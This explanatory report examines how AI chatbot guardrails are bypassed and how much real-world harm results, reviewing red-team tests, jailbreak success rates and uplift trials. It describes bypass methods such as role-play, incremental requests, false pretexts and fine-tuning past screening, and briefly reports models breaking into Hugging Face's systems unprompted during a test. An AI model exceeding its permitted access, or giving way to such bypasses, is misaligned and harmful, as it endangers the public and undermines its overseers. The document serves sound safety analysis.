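# Real-world harm from jailbreaks and guardrail bypasses of AI chatbots

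## Guardrails, bypasses and what counts as harm

Companies train AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to refuse some requests, including those for help building a bomb or defrauding a pensioner, and add further checks. People regularly get round these measures. Researchers do it to test them, hobbyists for fun, and some people because they want the forbidden help. Many demonstrations have been published, but most stop at the chatbot's answer, which leaves open whether anyone gets hurt as a result.

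The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the US government for Congress. Its report *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, describes covert tests that GAO staff ran that spring on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Two of the chatbots supplied information for a bombing with mass casualties, and the other two for attacks on the electrical grid, each in under 12 hours. Depending on the platform, the auditors met refusals, removed text or suspended accounts, but they got past these safeguards with common techniques. They also checked, through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, that the plans were viable.

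Nobody was hurt, because the people asking were auditors. Their test shows that a persistent user could get such output in spring 2026. It cannot show that someone who intended harm would have gone on to attack, or would have needed a chatbot to do so. GAO's evidence on whether a chatbot was needed is mixed. The information was not new, but the chatbots assembled it within hours instead of the weeks or months it would otherwise take.

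### The layers, and how people get past them

A guardrail is any measure meant to stop a chatbot from giving harmful help, and a bypass is any successful way around one. *SoK* (2025), a technical survey, uses "guardrail" only for a separate filter placed around the model. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, instead uses "misuse safeguards" for the technical measures that keep users from getting harmful information or actions from an AI system. The broad sense suits the question of harm because a would-be fraudster has to get past whatever measures are in place, whichever part of the product they belong to.

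Companies use several layers of guardrails. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this defence-in-depth. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes the usual comparison to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in the next.

The innermost guardrail is the model's trained refusal. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, explains that a model's first round of training, on huge amounts of internet text, gives it a wide range of abilities, some of them harmful. The developer then uses example answers and human ratings to train it to curb the harmful ones. Those abilities can survive this training, which is why an attacker can hope to recover them. Attackers get past a trained refusal by changing how the request looks. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) lists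 some familiar methods, including asking the model to play a character, approaching the forbidden request in small steps that each look harmless, and having a second AI system reword the request until one version works. These methods succeed because a generative model cannot easily distinguish a malicious request from an innocent one.

The next layer is a filter, a separate program that reads the user's message before it reaches the model, or the model's answer before it reaches the user, and blocks what it classifies as harmful. *SoK* counts an attack on such a product as successful only if the filter lets the exchange through and the model still produces harmful content. If each layer missed one attack in ten and the misses were unrelated, one in a hundred would get through. But a disguise that gets a request past the model may well get it past the filter too, in which case the second layer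 adds much less protection.

The outermost layer of safeguards monitors accounts. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a full version for a hypothetical developer. The developer checks users' identities and suspends, then warns, then bans those who repeatedly make suspicious requests. A human reviews the worst cases and reports them to the authorities. Real companies do some of this. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) say that people who circumvent safeguards may lose access, and according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), the company says it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI gave no breakdown, so it is unclear how many of those users had bypassed safeguards. Users can bypass account monitoring simply by opening a new account after a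 ban, or by spacing out requests so that none of them triggers a review.

Account measures often come too late to stop a given answer. Somebody can get a phishing letter with one request, and a ban cannot take back text the user has already copied. It can, however, interrupt somebody who needs many answers over a long period. Clymer and colleagues focus on such users, counting something as a misuse attempt only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it. They concede that their kind of safety argument is hard to make when a few requests are enough to do serious harm.

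The layers also differ between products. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) put the same request to four consumer chatbots in May and June 2026. Claude refused every version of it, Meta's chatbot blocked the conversation before it began, Gemini supplied harmful content, and ChatGPT was somewhere in between.

### Four cases that news reports merge

The headline "Chatbot helped attacker" can describe at least four different kinds of event, and only one of them is clearly a case of someone persuading a chatbot to do what it had refused to do.

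A jailbreak is a bypass that works through the way the user writes or sequences the prompts. NIST defines it in much the same way, as an attack through direct prompting that aims to get round restrictions on a model's output. Some jailbreaks take skill. The simplest is the pretext, a false claim of permission or purpose, such as "this is my own server". A pretext is hard to identify from a chat log alone, because a legitimate user would honestly give the same explanation. In this example, the claim is a jailbreak because the server belongs to someone else, which is a fact outside the chat.

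In a guardrail failure, the chatbot gives harmful help although the user did nothing to evade a refusal. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reported on a March 2026 test in which CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as users interested in committing violence. The testers included clues to their intent, which an attacker might have hidden, and eight of ten leading chatbots still assisted in more than half of their responses. GAO's 2025 spotlight mentions a less obvious form, in which a chatbot fails to discourage a user's interest in self-harm. Such failures may do more damage than jailbreaks, although they involve no bypass.

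A missing guardrail is a separate case, in which the maker never set the product up to refuse the request. The line between a missing guardrail and a jailbreak shifts when company policy changes. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it would restrict detailed reconstructions of past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. There may have been no rule against answering a plain request for one before the change, but getting the same answer afterward may require a jailbreak. A count of jailbreaks can therefore rise just because a company has prohibited more content.

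Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and a person who has the files can retrain the model until it stops refusing requests. Company filters and account checks don't apply either, because the user runs the model without going through a company. Removing the refusals this way is a bypass but not a jailbreak. NIST distinguishes jailbreaks, which require only the ability to send prompts, from attacks like this one, which require control over the model itself. Open-weight models matter mainly as a comparison with company chatbots. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* put them less than a year behind the leading closed models, so much of what a company's chatbot refuses today may soon be available from an open-weight model with its refusals removed.

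Harm that a model does on its own during a test is different from jailbreak harm, because no user is seeking forbidden help. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes one such case, in which OpenAI's models broke into parts of the AI company Hugging Face's systems without instructions to target it.

### From attempt to harm

Realised harm means injury, death, loss or abuse that happened to an identifiable person or organisation. A chatbot's output alone does not count, however alarming it is. A jailbreak leads to realised harm in five steps: attempt, bypass, usable output, action and harm.

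A hypothetical fraudster wants a letter that looks as if a bank sent it. He may never ask a chatbot, because he has an old letter he can copy. If he does ask, the chatbot refuses, so he claims that he runs a company and wants to train his staff to spot fraud. That pretext may fail too, or a filter may block the answer. Even if he gets a letter, it may be useless to him because it names no real branch, has a warning in the middle, or is in a language he cannot check. If the letter is good, he still needs addresses, an account to receive the money, and the nerve to go on, and many people who get this far will drop the idea. If he sends it, spam filters catch most copies, most of the remaining recipients ignore theirs, and the bank may stop the one payment that somebody tries to make. The chain reaches realised harm only if the payment goes through.

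The arithmetic is a multiplication:

H = N × b × u × a × h

N is the number of attempts, b is the share that get past the guardrails, u is the share of those bypasses that yield something usable, a is the share of people with usable output who act on it, and h is the share of those acts that hurt someone. Multiplying the five gives the number of cases of harm. With 1,000 attempts and made-up values of 50%, 40%, 10% and 20% for b, u, a and h, the result is four cases. If u, a and h are instead 80%, 80% and 50%, the result is 160 cases with the same bypass rate. A test that finds a bypass rate of 50% measures only b, so its result is consistent with either total.

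The values also can't be taken from different groups of people and then multiplied. Researchers routinely bypass guardrails without acting on the output, while a fraudster who persists through three refusals is probably more determined than the average person who asks. An average over everyone who succeeds in a bypass would therefore understate the danger from the few who intend harm and overstate the danger from the rest.

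Suppose one recipient pays. Whether she would have lost her money anyway can depend on which comparison we make. Clymer and colleagues compare the expected damage with an AI assistant on the market to the expected damage without one. This is one way to measure uplift (how much better a person does a harmful task with the chatbot than with the other tools available), and it shows whether the chatbot made things worse. To find out whether the *bypass* made things worse, we have to compare against a world in which the chatbot exists but the bypass fails. In that world the fraudster could still try another company's chatbot, download an open-weight model, or ask for an ordinary customer notice and change two lines himself. Because a phishing letter is so similar to an honest one, the refusal may have hindered him very little.

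Scale complicates the question of whether a harm would have happened without AI. GAO's spotlight cites an academic study which found that generative AI could cut the cost of phishing attacks by more than 95%. A fraudster who would have written ten letters by hand may send thousands with AI. He might have defrauded his first victim without it, but probably not his fiftieth.

### Four grades of evidence

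Cases differ in how much of the chain anyone has documented, and a simple scale keeps them apart.

| Grade | What the evidence shows | What it takes to show it | The invented fraudster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmful output only | A transcript or test result | A tester obtains the letter and puts it in a paper |
| 2 | Someone with harmful intent obtained the output | Evidence of who asked, and why | Police find the letter and a list of addresses on his laptop, all unsent |
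| 3 | Realised harm in which someone used a bypassed chatbot | A victim, and a record that ties the chat to the act | A recipient pays, and the chat log contains both the pretext and the letter |
| 4 | Realised harm that probably needed the bypass | All of that, plus good reason to think his other options would have failed | He had tried for months without the chatbot and produced nothing that anyone believed |

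GAO's attack plans are grade 1, although they are detailed. A plot that police stop in time is grade 2, and may also be a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The grades measure how strongly the bypass is linked to harm, not how severe the harm is, so a small theft can have a higher grade (4) than a bomb plot (2).

The step from grade 3 to grade 4 is the hard one because it always requires a judgement about what the offender would have done without the chatbot. A chat log can prove that the offender used a chatbot but can't settle that question, so the word "probably" belongs in the definition of grade 4. The scale excludes harm that follows a guardrail failure or a missing guardrail, even where the harm is grave and the chatbot's part in it is clear. Such cases are useful for comparison because they show what chatbots can contribute to harm when nobody has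 to trick them.

### Counting against the number of users

Even a count of well-graded cases misleads without a denominator, the number of chances for harm. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. If one in a million of them tried to get help with a crime in a given week, that would be 1,200 people, enough for heavy news coverage but a tiny share of users. The 200-odd police referrals come to about one for every six million weekly users. That ratio puts the count in context but is a poor measure of danger, because a referral is not a crime and the company refers only what it notices.

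Most users never ask for anything dangerous, so the number of users is also a crude denominator for a rate of harm. The number of attempted or successful bypasses would be better, but companies can count these only partially, because a bypass that works well may leave nothing in the logs to flag. The numerator is incomplete as well, since a harmful event is counted only if someone notices it and connects it with a chatbot.

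Any rate of harm per user depends on a user count that keeps changing. OpenAI (2025) reported more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025, up from 100 million in 2023 (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*). The 2026 figure suggests that use grew by roughly half in a year, though the comparison is rough because that figure seems to cover all of OpenAI's products. If recorded harms also rose by half over that year, the rate per user would not have changed.

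## Tests of whether guardrails can be bypassed

In most public tests of chatbot guardrails, a tester poses as someone who might want to hurt people, asks the chatbot for help and records its answers. Testers differ in how long they persist and whether they hide what they want, so bypass rates from different tests are rarely comparable.

### The GAO covert test

GAO staff put unusual effort into checking the output in their test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Senator Maggie Hassan requested the test and has since argued that, unless Congress acts, a major AI-assisted attack is a question of "when — not if" (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*). GAO picked the four platforms from usage statistics and chose the two scenarios, the bombing and the grid attack, after discussions with experts. It randomly assigned each platform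 only one scenario and a letter from A to D, and did not publish which letter belongs to which company. The results therefore can't be used to rank the companies, and they don't show whether the two platforms that produced grid plans would have refused questions about bombs for longer.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the full report, describes how the investigators opened individual accounts under invented identities, posing as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They first tried existing prompts from NIST, the non-profit research organisation MITRE and academic studies, but these prompts failed on all four platforms. They then improvised, writing each follow-up in response to the chatbot's last answer, and this worked on all four. They had planned to stop after 24 working hours on any platform where they had no success, but they succeeded on each in under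 12 hours. They started on free accounts and later paid for subscriptions to Claude, Gemini and Grok to get higher usage limits.

The ready-made prompts failed, which is to the companies' credit because those are the easiest for a would-be attacker to copy. If GAO had stopped there, it would have reported a bypass rate of 0%, but it kept trying and reached 100% on the same products. A bypass rate therefore means little unless we also know how much effort the testers were prepared to make.

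An invented novice profile changes what the company sees, but not the tester's skill. Kevin Walsh, who presented the findings, directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, and his colleagues may well have been better than a typical angry amateur at noticing which partial refusals were worth pushing on.

Brinsa reports that GAO investigators checked the plans by consulting a bomb squad commander and a specialist from an association of electric companies, visiting suggested locations, photographing suggested materials in shops, and looking into whether buying them would trigger a report to the authorities, but did not build anything. GAO called information viable if a person could probably carry out a plan made with it, which is a lower bar than the attack succeeding.

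The plans also contained mistakes. According to Mascaro, one put the roads in the wrong place, and another missed high walls that would have hidden the targets from view. An attacker who visited the site would notice such errors, as the investigators did. Errors in technical instructions are harder for a novice to catch, and GAO checked those instructions less thoroughly because it could not verify every step safely or in the time it had.

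ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) adds that the investigators ran the experiment only once on each platform. All four attempts succeeded, but if such a session worked only 47% of the time, four successes in a row would still happen about one time in twenty (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). One trial per platform is also far too few to estimate any one company's rate. This uncertainty is not very reassuring, because someone with a 47% chance per session would have a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in two sessions, assuming the sessions were independent. Two sessions would take perhaps two or three days.

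Account monitoring reacted only after the investigators had the information. Brinsa writes that after testing ended, one company suspended the covert account, and parts of the chat history on two other platforms disappeared the following day. GAO could not tell whether guardrails or technical errors caused those deletions.

### The companies' replies

Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026), which relays reporting by the news channel MS NOW, says the companies conceded that people can extract dangerous information from their products. But they objected that the test had no control group to show whether the same material was available through a search engine. In such a group, investigators would work on the same scenarios for the same number of hours, using a search engine instead of a chatbot. The experts would then judge both sets of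 plans without knowing which tool had been used. GAO randomised which platform got which scenario, but not which people got which tool.

The objection is correct about uplift. The danger GAO points to is that work could take hours instead of weeks or months. The test measured the hours, but without a search-engine group it did not measure the weeks or months, so the size of the time saving is a matter of judgement.

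The objection that a search engine might have turned up the same material does not weaken the finding about guardrails. The companies had decided that their products should refuse such requests, the products refused at first, and the investigators got the material anyway. The objection is also somewhat at odds with the companies' own practice. If a plan assembled by a chatbot adds nothing to what anyone can look up, refusing to assemble one protects nobody and inconveniences novelists and security staff. The companies presumably refuse because they think such a plan might add something, and a control group would help them find out whether it does.

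According to Brinsa, OpenAI replied that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and judged that three of them, slightly under 1%, fell short of its current policy expectations. This is compatible with GAO's finding, because a company that grades responses one at a time can report a very good score for a conversation that ended badly. The three responses may have held the information that mattered, or the investigators may have built their plan largely from answers that were acceptable individually. Small failure rates also add up over a long conversation. If each answer had an independent 1% chance of being bad, a user who asked 300 questions would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one bad answer (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Real answers aren't independent, since a persistent user learns from each refusal, and that probably raises the risk.

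Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models. All four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring, according to ABC News. That is plausible, so the results may not apply to the chatbots people use in December 2026. Only a repeat of the test could confirm the improvements, and investigators would have to improvise again, because the fixed prompts failed the first time.

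SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, pointed out that GAO had used a paid American account, which it said carries a "lower risk profile" and different moderation rules. An anonymous free account might have produced a different result. But subscriptions to consumer chatbots are cheap, and an attacker in the United States can buy one. The stronger argument for treating paying customers leniently is that a payment card makes them easier to identify afterwards. That may deter a fraudster, but it is unlikely to deter somebody who does not expect to survive.

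According to Mascaro, Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify GAO's findings. GAO sensibly withheld its techniques and many of its results so that nobody could reuse them, but this also means that independent researchers cannot tell whether the plans were as good as GAO thought.

### Users who did not hide their intent

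The test by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, required much less ingenuity. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and put 18 scenarios to ten chatbots, including school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings. According to SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026), they used the default free versions between 5 November and 11 December 2025. They classed about three-quarters of the 720 responses as containing actionable help, and published the results in March 2026.

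These testers planted clues to their intent, including racist remarks, antisemitic terms and the vocabulary of misogynist forums. Most of what CCDH recorded is therefore guardrail failure, so its 75% figure is not a bypass rate.

The averages don't show how widely the chatbots differed. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that Perplexity assisted in 100% of responses and Meta AI in 97%, while only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time. Claude discouraged the user in 76% of its responses. If CCDH spread its 720 responses evenly, each chatbot gave 72, or four per scenario, and Meta AI assisted in 70. A gap as wide as the one between Perplexity and Claude is very unlikely to be chance. Smaller gaps might be, particularly as answers within one scenario tend to resemble each other. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly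 Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* called the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour.

The meaning of "help" in CCDH's percentages is more questionable than the sample size. Security Management's examples include ChatGPT giving maps of a high school campus to a user interested in school violence, and Copilot giving detailed advice on rifles after a remark about needing to be careful. A school map is usually public. GAO asked experts whether the information it obtained would let someone carry out an attack, but CCDH's percentages are not based on a comparable check. The companies' complaint about search engines therefore applies more strongly to CCDH than to GAO.

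Still, the fact that a map is publicly available is a poor defence for giving it to a user who appears to be thirteen and has just expressed an interest in shooting people. A librarian who did the same would have made a serious mistake. A chatbot can instead discourage the user or refer them to a crisis line, as Claude did in many of its refusals. In seven cases Character.AI, a service built around invented personas, actively encouraged violence. CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, wrote that a user can move from a vague impulse to a more detailed plan within minutes. The test shows that a user can get the information for such a plan within minutes, but it included no users with a violent impulse, so it could not show whether anyone would go on to form a plan.

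Claude did best in CCDH's test, but a few months later GAO extracted an attack plan from it, as it did from the other three chatbots. A chatbot can be good at recognising a user who sounds dangerous and still be fooled by one who has learned to sound harmless. The two tests used different versions, accounts and questions, so the results don't show that Claude's safeguards had weakened.

### Repeated attempts, long conversations and retraining

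Unlike the two studies, NBC News ran the same bypass hundreds of times, which is necessary to estimate a success rate. It published its results for several OpenAI models in October 2025. Its reporters used one known jailbreak to ask for help with weapons, including chemical and biological ones. The jailbreak worked in 93% of attempts on the smaller model o4-mini, 49% on GPT-5-mini, and 243 of 250 attempts on two of OpenAI's open-weight models. GPT-5, then the company's flagship, refused all 20 times.

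GPT-5 refused all 20 times, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, so the test does not show that it was immune even to this one method. The contrast with GPT-5-mini still matters, because ChatGPT at the time switched users to a smaller model once they had used up their allowance on the larger one. The same user could therefore encounter both a strong guardrail and a weak one in a single day. How well a company protects the public depends on the weakest model it makes available, so testing only the flagship will overstate that protection.

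GAO's single prepared prompts failed but its conversations succeeded, a pattern that the networking company Cisco had measured on a larger scale. In November 2025, Cisco researchers reported tests of eight open-weight models, first with single prompts and then with attacks spread over several turns. The longer attacks succeeded between 26% and 93% of the time, depending on the model, which was two to ten times the rate for single prompts. Over several turns, an attacker needs the model to give way only once, and the earlier exchanges can make a harmful request look innocent. Cisco's results suggest that safety scores based on single prompts, as many published scores are, are a poor measure of how well a model resists a patient user.

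FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, studied an attack that changes the model itself rather than the conversation. Some companies let paying developers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) and screen those examples for harmful material. In work published in 2025, FAR.AI's researchers got past the screening and produced versions of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models that complied fully with requests for help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. They called the method jailbreak-tuning, although by this report's definitions it is a bypass, not a jailbreak.

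Retraining a model through a company's service takes more preparation than an ordinary chat, and it leaves the company with an account, a payment and a copy of the training data. But the retrained model no longer refuses, so the user does not have to bypass the guardrails again for each new question. That may be well worth the trouble for someone who expects to need hundreds of answers, though someone with a single request would hardly bother.

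### How much effort a bypass takes

The British government's AI Security Institute has tested more systems than any of these groups, usually with the developers' cooperation. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic*, found that safeguards were improving but that every system tested had vulnerabilities. Because skilled teams have managed to bypass the safeguards each time, recording only whether they succeed would not show any improvement, so the institute also tracks how long its experts need.

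The institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in a model released six months later, roughly a fortyfold increase. Developers had invested most in safeguards against biological misuse, and the institute found that protection varied a great deal between companies and types of request. The seven-hour figure is therefore not an estimate of how long a fraudster would need to obtain a phishing letter.

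These figures also aren't directly comparable with GAO's "under 12 hours", because the institute's experts were looking for one method that would unlock many dangerous answers, while GAO's investigators needed only a single plan. Working with a developer also gives testers advantages that criminals lack. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave government researchers access to their models, and that the researchers found previously unknown vulnerabilities and attack techniques. Companies invite such testers largely so that they can fix vulnerabilities before anyone else discovers them.

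The number of hours an expert needs to bypass a guardrail is a better measure than the bypass rate, because it helps show who the guardrail would keep out. A guardrail that takes ten minutes to bypass deters almost nobody. One that takes a working day deters the idly curious and probably many angry people, but a day is a small part of the time someone would spend preparing a serious attack.

Discovering a jailbreak takes effort that the next person to use it may not need to repeat. If an expert spends seven hours finding a universal jailbreak and shares it with 99 other people, the average is about four minutes per person. Companies' best response is to find and block the method quickly, so how long a jailbreak keeps working after people start sharing it may matter as much as how long it took to find. Laboratory tests measure the time needed to find a jailbreak but seldom how long it keeps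 working once shared.

All of this evidence is grade 1 on the four-grade scale. The tests show that a sufficiently persistent person can bypass the guardrails of every major chatbot examined, and roughly how many hours it takes. They help estimate b in the formula from the first section, the share of attempts that get through. GAO's site visits and expert interviews also provide some evidence about u, the share of bypasses that yield usable output. The tests don't measure how many malicious people make the attempt or go on to act, because everyone in the sample was paid to try and had no intention of acting.

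## How much a successful bypass adds

A bypass matters only if it gives users something useful that they couldn't have found about as easily elsewhere. GAO's test had no group using a search engine for comparison, so it could not show whether that was the case. Several research teams have run trials that included such a group, and in these trials chatbots helped novices much more with problems on a screen than with work in a laboratory.

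### How researchers measure uplift

A typical trial randomly divides volunteers into two groups and gives both the same task. One group can use a chatbot and the internet, while the other can use only the internet. The difference between their results is the uplift. Random assignment keeps the most capable people from ending up mostly in one group.

Early trials found that chatbots added little. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an OpenAI evaluation with 100 participants, in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild, statistically non-significant advantage on questions about creating a biological threat. In an exercise by the research organisation RAND, which covered models from the summer of 2023, attack plans written with a chatbot were not significantly more viable than plans written without one. Both results are now out of date.

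Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights ran a much larger trial, described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). They asked 527 non-experts to plan a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack for a fictional attacker. Some had only ordinary internet access, some had an unreleased model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model one day and revised it with the model the next. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which tools the writers had used.

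The researchers called uplift "material" only if the improvement was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scoring range, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met that standard. Yet the experts rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the field. The highest share was for chemical plans, where the model gave no material uplift. A transcript of expert-level advice is therefore weak evidence that the advice helped.

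The standard is strict enough to miss real effects, so "no material uplift" doesn't mean there was none. A model that helped people improve a plan but not write one wouldn't meet the standard, and chemical plans did improve on some practical measures when participants revised them. Amazon retrained the model and adjusted its filters to address the radiological result before wider release, and reported that the results of a repeat test fell below the thresholds. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the scores are experts' estimates of what would have happened.

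Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which ten novices used the company's Beam model to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, and ten used a rival model, Kimi K3. This is a sensible test of whether releasing Beam would add to the danger, given that Kimi K3 exists. But no group worked with the internet alone, so the trial could not directly measure uplift over ordinary tools. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, but this is quite tentative because each group had only ten people and one score was extreme.

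### Novices at the laboratory bench

Planning a laboratory procedure is much easier than carrying it out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure how much AI helps beginners with the practical work. The participants were ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked at a laboratory bench. They attempted a common procedure in which bacteria take up a piece of DNA and produce a protein. Three of the five people with ChatGPT and the internet succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet.

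With groups that small, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large in ChatGPT's favour about one time in four. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, and the paper reports three successes in the control group after second attempts, although its text implies two. The pilot mainly showed that such trials are feasible but awkward to run. During preparation, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that handled video and sound, but it repeatedly told volunteers to press red buttons that their machines did not have.

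*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They received objectives but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. Their tasks modelled the steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

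Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to support much of a conclusion, though the result is often taken as reassuring. The researchers chose the trial's size expecting about 19% to succeed without chatbots and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, a trial this size would have detected a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of chatbots runs from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by more than two and a half.

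The results for partial progress are slightly less reassuring. Growing cells was the one core task that many people completed, and 68.8% of the chatbot group succeeded at it, against 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The researchers also tracked 22 steps across the later tasks, and a larger share of the chatbot group reached the step in 21 cases. After the trial, they pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. These data fit a modest benefit best, but it is still possible that chatbots gave no benefit.

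One explanation for the poor results is that bench work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and can't easily get from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, which supports this. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' transcripts with colleagues from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and found that the chatbots had also frequently given wrong advice. They also show a 2026 model recommending the correct materials and method where a mid-2025 model had chosen the wrong ones.

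How long the 2025 result will hold depends on this distinction. Better models would change little if the whole problem was participants' lack of manual skill, but if wrong advice was a large part of it, some of that protection is probably already gone. Only a new trial can show how much, because inexperienced people would still have to carry out the better advice.

### Biology and hacking on a screen

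The gap between the groups is far wider on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, ranging from multiple-choice questions on virology to writing code for laboratory work. The novices had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Chatbots raised average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

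The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats the phrase. The figure appears to be an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer, not the share of right answers. Accuracy of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%. Accuracy therefore rose roughly three and a half times, which is still a large effect.

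The design has weaknesses too. For six of the eight problem sets, the results come from ten people who alternated between working with and without chatbots. The researchers randomly assigned only the other 47 participants, who did the coding and long-form tasks. Novices with chatbots beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, but the experts had to work without chatbots and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

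Chatbots made no measurable difference on one long virology problem, where the internet-only group scored 0.58 and the chatbot group 0.53. The researchers had given both groups the scientific paper the task was based on. This suggests that chatbots usually help partly by finding the right source, which would matter less to an attacker who already has it. The result is weak evidence, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

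Chatbots are even better suited to hacking, because their output is often code that the user can run at once. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied penetration testing, in which people break into a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The researchers matched 40 testers in pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly gave one member of each pair an AI coding agent. Everyone then had eight hours to attack identical copies of a practice network. The average score was 65.95 with AI and 26.75 without, and the person with AI did better in 18 of the 20 pairs, although the highest score came from someone working without AI. Thirteen of the 20 people with AI found weaknesses on machines inside the internal network, compared with three of the 20 without.

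These testers had hacking experience, so the trial does not show what a complete beginner could do, but it suggests why results differ so much between coding and lab work. A tester whose code fails can paste the error message into the chatbot and try again within a minute. A novice who has contaminated a dish of cells may not find out for days, and may then describe the problem too badly for even a good model to diagnose it.

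Models working alone also did well in both computer-based trials. In the biology trial, they often did better than the novices they were meant to help. In the hacking trial, the agent scored 76 by itself, above the average for people who used it, although it never got into the internal network. The trials may therefore understate how much the same models can do for someone who knows when to let them work alone.

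### How much of the uplift comes from the bypass

The trials compare people who have a chatbot with people who don't. A bypass adds less than that, because a chatbot whose guardrails hold will still answer plenty of questions. Let I be the chance of success with the internet alone, G the chance with a chatbot whose guardrails work, and B the chance once someone has bypassed them. Then

B − I = (G − I) + (B − G)

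The left side is the total uplift, and only the last bracket is the bypass's contribution. Suppose the chances are 5% without the chatbot, 12% with its guardrails in place and 15% with a bypass. The total uplift is ten percentage points, but seven of them come from help the chatbot gives anyone who asks, and the bypass adds the other three.

None of the trials measured all three. Hong and colleagues switched off the filters for the whole chatbot group, so their result resembles B − I, at least for a bypass that defeats the filters. But much of the help a beginner needs with growing cells is ordinary teaching, which a chatbot with its filters on might well give too. Yu and colleagues chose their model partly because it would support authorised testing without frequent safety interruptions, so there was little to bypass.

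Zhang and colleagues left the guardrails on, and 89.6% of the participants who used chatbots gave no indication that the guardrails caused them trouble. The researchers conclude that safeguards hardly hinder dangerous use. This slightly overstates the result, because the participants were working on test questions rather than a weapon, and a company may reasonably allow many such questions. But if a chatbot with guardrails already provides most of the uplift, counting jailbreaks will miss most of the problem.

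A stricter guardrail lowers G, so a bypass adds more. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an extreme case. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a filter diverted almost all biology questions to a weaker model. The company's own assessments had found that Fable 5 could give a malicious user "significant uplift", meaning abilities that the user could not find anywhere else. Anthropic refined the filter in August, which cut diverted biology requests by about 85%, but virology and other risky subjects stayed blocked. It gave no trial figures to support the claim about uplift. If the claim is right, somebody who bypassed the filter would gain considerably more than the participants in the 2025 laboratory trial did.

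### Whether a jailbroken answer is a worse answer

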